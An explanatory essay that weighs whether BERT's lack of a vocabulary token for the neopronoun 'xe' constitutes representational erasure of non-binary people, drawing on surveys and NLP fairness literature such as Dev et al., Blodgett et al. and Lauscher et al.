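About 60% of the participants' mistakes with neopronouns were case errors, which also remained common in Pythia after it had new tokens. Callaway attributes the advantage of neopronouns over the invented sets to their resemblance to existing pronouns. Xem ends like him and them, and all the forms of xe begin with the same letter. Whole-word tokens don't encode these similarities, so giving every form its own token may remove a clue that people find useful.

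## Whether a missing vocabulary entry is erasure

In most uses of BERT, the missing entry for xe does not by itself obscure or invalidate anyone. The main exception is a program that has BERT predict a single masked token, because it can never produce xe. The missing entry is a sign that people who use xe seldom appear in the training text. Software harms these people when it treats them worse, for example by failing to link xe to someone's name, which can happen whether or not xe has an entry.

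### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that stands for something, such as the vector BERT computes for "he". In discussions of society, the word refers to whether and how a group appears in books, news or software. The phrase "representational erasure" draws on both senses. Dev and colleagues support the claim of erasure with evidence about vectors and vocabulary entries, but they define erasure as something that happens to people's identities.

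A word can have a vector that associates the group it names with bad traits. In the GloVe vectors that Dev and colleagues trained, "man" was close to "good" and "great", while "transman" was close to "dishonest" and "careless". A program that fills in a form letter ("Sam left … coat on the train") can also insert xyr correctly without any vector for it.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) defines two kinds of harm from automated systems that Solon Barocas and others distinguished in 2017. A system does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. It does representational harm, which includes erasure, when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

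Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to give later effects that nobody had measured, such as unfair hiring, as their motivation. But the reviewers also hold that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps to keep some groups below others. On that view, Dev and colleagues don't need to show that anyone lost a job, but they need more evidence than a vector to show that BERT represents people badly in the social sense.

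Chien and Danks (2024) argue in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that these harms are changes in what people believe and feel, and that visible behaviour is only evidence of them. In one of their examples, a program wrongly labels a loan applicant a credit risk. The applicant still gets the loan and loses no money, but may come to think less of themselves.

By this standard, a gap in BERT's vocabulary file differs from a gap in a spellchecker's word list. One person in Dev and colleagues' survey complained that spelling and grammar checkers almost always mark neopronouns as wrong. Someone who types xyr own pronoun and sees a red line under it learns that the software doesn't accept the word. Hardly anyone looks at BERT's vocabulary, so its gaps can affect people only through what another program does.

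### The cycle of erasure

Dev and colleagues use "erasure" in two ways. The first is the accidental or intentional invalidation or obscuring of non-binary identities. Their example is Genderify, a service that guessed a person's gender from a name, email address or username and offered only male and female. The second is the spread of stereotypes about non-binary people. They propose that language technology can keep erasure going in a cycle:

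1. Models learn from text that mostly treats gender as male or female, and reproduce the misgendering and erasure in it.
2. People take what the models produce as true and scientific.
3. Writers absorb these ideas, and so do other models. The writers then portray non-binary characters as stereotypes or leave them out.
4. The new text adds to the erasure, and the next models learn from it.

Their own evidence bears on the first step. The pronoun *he* is more than 3,000 times as common as *xe* in Wikipedia, and both GloVe and BERT handled *xe* badly. They introduce the cycle with "we posit" and rely on other people's work for the later steps. For the third step, they cite a 2016 study of gender bias in an online community of fiction writers. BERT came out two years later, so that study can't show that writers copy models like it. This weakness is common in the field. Chien and Danks found that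 many accounts of representational harm associate a system's output with a social problem without spelling out how one causes the other.

A little arithmetic shows what the cycle would need. Let p be the share of sentences in the training text that use xe as a pronoun. Suppose models write a fraction m of the next round of text and use xe k times as often as their training text did, while people go on using it at the old rate. Then:

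new share = p × (1 − m + m × k)

If models write 30% of the text and use xe half as often as their training text did, its share falls from p to 0.85p in the first round. It then levels off at about 0.82p, because people still write 70% of the text and use xe as often as before. The share keeps falling only if people copy the lower rate each round, as the cycle assumes, and would then be about 0.44p after five rounds. If models use xe as often as their training text did (k = 1), nothing changes. If people start using xe 25% more often while models still use it half as often as their training text did, the share rises to (0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 0.5)p = 1.025p in the first round.

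Dev and colleagues measured none of these quantities. Later models tend to replace neopronouns with he or she, which suggests that k is below 1. But *Queer NLP*, a 2026 survey of research by Weber, Wang and colleagues, cites a 2021 study of Twitter and Reddit in which gender-neutral words such as "partner" and "folks" became steadily more common. That study shows that usage can change quickly, but it doesn't test the cycle, because most people had not yet used a chatbot in 2021.

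### The 2021 survey

Dev and colleagues recruited the 19 non-binary respondents to their survey through social media and mailing lists. Sixteen used they, sometimes along with other pronouns, and one used xe. All but two were white, and none was Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Eight were researchers and six were software engineers.

The respondents tried public demonstrations of named entity recognition (finding names in a text and labelling them as people, organisations and so on), coreference resolution and machine translation. For each task, they were asked whether they could see or think of cases with an undesirable outcome for non-binary genders, and then how severe the harm would be, from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives). Between 14 and 17 people answered each severity question. The averages here come from the published percentages.

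| Task | Could think of a bad outcome | Representational harm | Allocational harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 84.2% (16 of 19) | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Coreference resolution | 84.2% (16 of 19) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Machine translation | 89.5% (17 of 19) | 3.7 | 3.5 |

They gave three examples. A program that screens job applications might reject someone because it doesn't recognise their name, since many non-binary people choose names that are also ordinary nouns or are a single letter. A ranking of researchers by how often articles mention them might miss mentions that use xe. A program that prepares leases might fill in he or she for a tenant who uses they, who would then have to sign a false statement or give up the home.

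Only the researcher's case involves a neopronoun. The applicant's problem is a name, and the tenant's involves "they", which already has an entry in BERT's vocabulary, so adding an entry for "xe" would help neither of them. One respondent, discussing translation, thought it likely that neopronouns "are represented as unknown tokens" and saw this as part of queer erasure. BERT's tokeniser splits "xe" into pieces rather than treating it as an unknown token.

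A survey this small can show that people with relevant experience consider certain harms realistic, and it can turn up cases that researchers hadn't considered, but it can't show how often the harms occur. The 19 respondents weren't a random sample, and they were asked what could happen, not what had happened to them. Even in a random sample, 16 out of 19 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 62% to 94%. Dev and colleagues acknowledge the narrow sample and say their main aim was to test the survey's design. Later work has surveyed more people. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, draws its test material from a survey of more than 100 queer German speakers.

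### From a missing entry to harm

To get from the vocabulary to harm, the argument needs four premises:

1. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for xe.
2. Personal pronouns normally have entries, so this is unequal treatment and not an ordinary gap.
3. The missing entry makes software handle xe worse than he or she.
4. Software that handles xe worse obscures or invalidates the people who use it.

The premise about the vocabulary holds for xe, though not for ze in the uncased version.

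A missing entry for a pronoun isn't like a missing entry for most other words. He, she and they have entries in all their common forms, and people need a pronoun in almost any text about a person, whereas they can write about a puppeteer for pages without naming the job. These differences are the reply to an obvious objection to the claim of unequal treatment, which is that a list of some 30,000 entries has to leave out most English words, including "puppeteer", and nobody considers that omission erasure.

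The program that built BERT's vocabulary had no category for pronouns. It included "he" because the word is common, and the same rule left out "xe". Applying one rule to every word can still produce unequal results. Lack of space doesn't justify the omission, because the uncased vocabulary has 994 empty placeholders, enough for nearly 200 pronoun sets of five forms each. Google could have added the best-known neopronouns by hand, although their vectors would have meant little without more text to train on.

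Nobody at Google seems to have meant to exclude anyone, but Dev and colleagues' definition covers accidental erasure. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), which Dev also co-wrote, defines erasure as a lack of adequate representation "whether intentional or not". That is reasonable for a definition of harm, since intention matters more for how much blame someone deserves. A building with steps at every entrance keeps out people in wheelchairs even if the architect never thought about them.

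The premise that the missing entry makes software worse is only partly true. Splitting does seem to make xe harder for some models, but adding tokens helped greatly only in models that also received extra text. For BERT, the missing entry alone decides the result in one task, filling a single gap. Some respondents worried that autocomplete would suggest only he and she. A writing tool that used BERT to fill one gap in "Alex lost xyr keys. … was upset" could suggest he, she or they but never xe. For someone who goes by xe, "erasure" would fairly describe that tool.

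Elsewhere, the last premise depends on what the software does. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a way to check. They reviewed nine papers that use the idea of erasure and found that researchers rarely say what a better result would look like. The word implies that something is absent that could have been present, so a claim of erasure needs a comparison. They define erasure as giving a target less emphasis than it would have in an alternative that does less to repeat an unjust pattern. Anyone who makes such a claim has to specify six things. Here they are for BERT's vocabulary and for the program that ranks researchers by how often articles mention them:

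| What to specify | BERT's vocabulary | The ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what disappears | the pronoun xe | a researcher who goes by xe |
| Where it happens | the list of entries | the published ranking |
| The unjust pattern | text leaves out people who use neopronouns | the same |
| The information it should reflect | the training text | articles that mention the researcher as xe |
| The better alternative | a list that includes xe | a ranking that counts those mentions |
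| The loss of emphasis | two tokens instead of one | a lower position |

The case against the ranking program is strong because the program misses mentions that are in the articles, and a correct count would rank the researcher higher. The case against the vocabulary is weaker because the training text hardly used xe as a pronoun. Liu and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to call it erasure when a summary omits a nationality that the original article never gave. But they point out that people may expect a general system to cover more than its training text does. A critic could therefore say that BERT should reflect English as people use it, not just as it appears in Wikipedia and a collection of books.

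A vocabulary that includes xe could leave the people who use the pronoun just as invisible as one that omits it. GloVe had an entry for xe, but its vector ended up near product codes.

Liu and colleagues mainly discuss what systems produce, but they accept that erasure can also result from how developers design a system or choose its data. The charge of erasure therefore applies better to the training text than to the vocabulary.

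Other definitions are narrower. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) treats erasure as something a system does with language that disempowers a group by making people in a social hierarchy seem more alike than they are. A model that rewrites everyone's pronouns as he or she could fit that description, but a vocabulary could not, because a list of tokens isn't a statement about anybody.

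*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists denying people the opportunity to identify themselves separately from erasing social groups. The first harm describes the lease well, since the tenant is visible in it but under the wrong pronoun. For the missing entry itself, "omission" is more accurate than "erasure", because "erasure" suggests that xe was once in the vocabulary.

### Pronouns as an open class

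Linguists traditionally treat pronouns as a closed class, a small set of words that speakers rarely add to. Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, argue that this no longer describes English. Besides sets such as xe and ze, they found people who use pronouns made from nouns (vamp, vampself), numbers, emoji or their own names.

To see whether such words occur in ordinary discussion, they searched 127 million lines of Reddit text for unfamiliar words ending in "self" or "selves". They found 9,075 different strings, most of which occurred only once. Many were not pronouns, such as "non-self", a term from Buddhist philosophy. But the results also included "xemself", which appeared 24 times, and rare words such as "peachself".

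No vocabulary could list all of these in advance. That is a good reason not to aim for a complete list, but not a reason to leave out xe, which is far better established than peachself. A dictionary can't contain every word either, but people may still fairly complain when it omits a word that thousands use.

Lauscher and colleagues set out five requirements for language technology and asked people how much they agreed with each, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (absolutely). The averages come from 39 adults, most of them non-binary. An earlier trial with 149 people showed the same trends.

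| A system should | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| not assume a person's identity or pronouns | 4.38 |
| handle existing pronouns, including neopronouns | 4.62 |
| accept new pronouns at any time | 4.38 |
| allow for several, alternating or changing pronouns | 4.46 |
| let people specify their own pronouns | 4.62 |

The researchers recruited through LGBTQIA+ networks, so the figures say little about what the general public wants.

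Splitting helps meet the requirement to accept new pronouns at any time. A system with a fixed list of whole words can't represent a pronoun that someone invented last week, but BERT can at least read it as pieces if its vocabulary has entries for all the characters. When an emoji pronoun has no entry, the gap in the vocabulary does remove the word, because the tokeniser replaces it with the unknown token and makes it indistinguishable from any other emoji pronoun without an entry.

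Lauscher and colleagues compare the usual approach, in which a model learns each pronoun from text, with three others. One puts every pronoun other than he and she into a class called "other". This class can include new pronouns, but it groups together people who may have little in common. Dev and colleagues report that respondents found a single third category harmful.

Another approach is delexicalisation, which replaces every pronoun with the same marker, so that a model has to use the rest of the text to determine whom each one refers to. The researchers tried this on a coreference system built on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. The system's score combines the share of its links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds.

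| Where the marker replaced the pronouns | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| nowhere | 80.6 |
| only in the test texts | 59.4 |
| in the training and test texts | 76.4 |

The first drop shows how heavily the system relied on the particular pronouns. After training with the marker, it lost only 4.2 points, even though the researchers had also replaced words such as "I" and "you". The system now handles xe and he identically because neither appears in its input.

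But treating all pronouns equally in this way also removes information. If Anna goes by she, the pronoun in "Sam told Anna that xe had won" shows that Sam won, and the marker hides that clue. The software also has to recognise xe as a pronoun before replacing it. If it takes xe for a noun, it will leave the word as it is, and the old problem returns at the replacement step. The method doesn't help with writing either, because the program must eventually choose a real pronoun.

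Lauscher and colleagues think it best to handle a person's pronouns late, either by training the model further or by substituting the right forms when someone uses the system. They judge that this can meet all five requirements, though they didn't test it. A program might write a draft with "they" and then put in xe, xem and xyr, which would also mean changing "they were" to "xe was". If the substitution happens outside the model, xe needs no vocabulary entry.

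### Common usage and stated requests

Another objection is that a language model should describe English as it is. People rarely write xe, so a model that rarely predicts it is accurate. This is a good defence of BERT's low figures for xe in the occupation test, which gives no clue to anyone's pronouns. A critic would have to say what probability xe should get, and there is no obvious answer. Liu and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a study of "geographic erasure", which compared how often a model named each country after "I am from …" with how many English speakers live there. They ask why the probabilities should match those population figures rather than, say, the home countries of the model's users.

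The defence that a model follows common usage fails once a text has stated someone's pronouns. Suppose that one sentence in 100,000 about an unspecified person uses xe, but 95% of texts continue with xe after saying that Sam uses it. A model that follows common usage should give xe a probability of 0.00001 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. If it writes "he" after the text says that Sam uses xe, the output is wrong about usage as well as disrespectful to Sam. The possessive in Dev and colleagues' misgendering test is weaker evidence than a statement of someone's pronouns, but it is still a reason not to choose "he".

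A developer can therefore reject any quota for neopronouns and still accept that a system should follow a stated request. Researchers can also measure whether the system follows that request, whereas a general appeal to fair representation gives them nothing definite to measure.

### Profiling and filtering

Some people might be safer if software handled their pronouns badly. A respondent to the 2021 survey warned that programs that link information about a person from different places could out trans and non-binary people, or reveal a name they no longer use. Someone who goes by xe among friends may go by she at work. A coreference system that follows both pronouns correctly would make it easier to link what is written about that person in each setting.

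Filtering is a related risk. Weber and colleagues describe several studies in which automatic moderation classed words such as "gay", "trans" and "queer" as toxic even when people used them neutrally or positively. Developers have also removed queer material from training data because they feared it might be offensive. If a filter learned that xe usually appears in such material, it might remove posts that contain the pronoun.

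A missing vocabulary entry offers little protection against either risk, because anyone can find posts containing xe with an ordinary text search. These risks are better reasons to restrict profiling and test filters than to leave a model unable to read a pronoun. They also show why people don't always want better recognition. Weber and colleagues discuss "critical refusal", in which people decline to let a system label them, for example by leaving a gender field blank or writing ambiguously on purpose. Someone who takes that position may not see an entry for xe as an improvement.

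### The debate in 2026

Pronouns have become one of the main subjects of research on queer people and language technology. Weber and colleagues reviewed 86 papers from the main archive of computational linguistics, 25 of which dealt with gender-neutral pronouns and neopronouns. More than three quarters of the 86 covered English, and very few involved queer people in developing or evaluating the methods. Researchers more often used pronouns, identity terms and automatic scores instead of asking them.

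The reviewers also find the field too reactive. Researchers identify a bias in an existing model and sometimes propose a correction, but developers then release new models without it. Much of the work uses sentence templates or artificially altered text, which can expose serious faults but doesn't show how people write. Few papers examine where training text comes from, though the shortage of sentences about people who use xe begins there. Weber and colleagues recommend that communities help collect the data, as speakers of languages with little digital text have already done.
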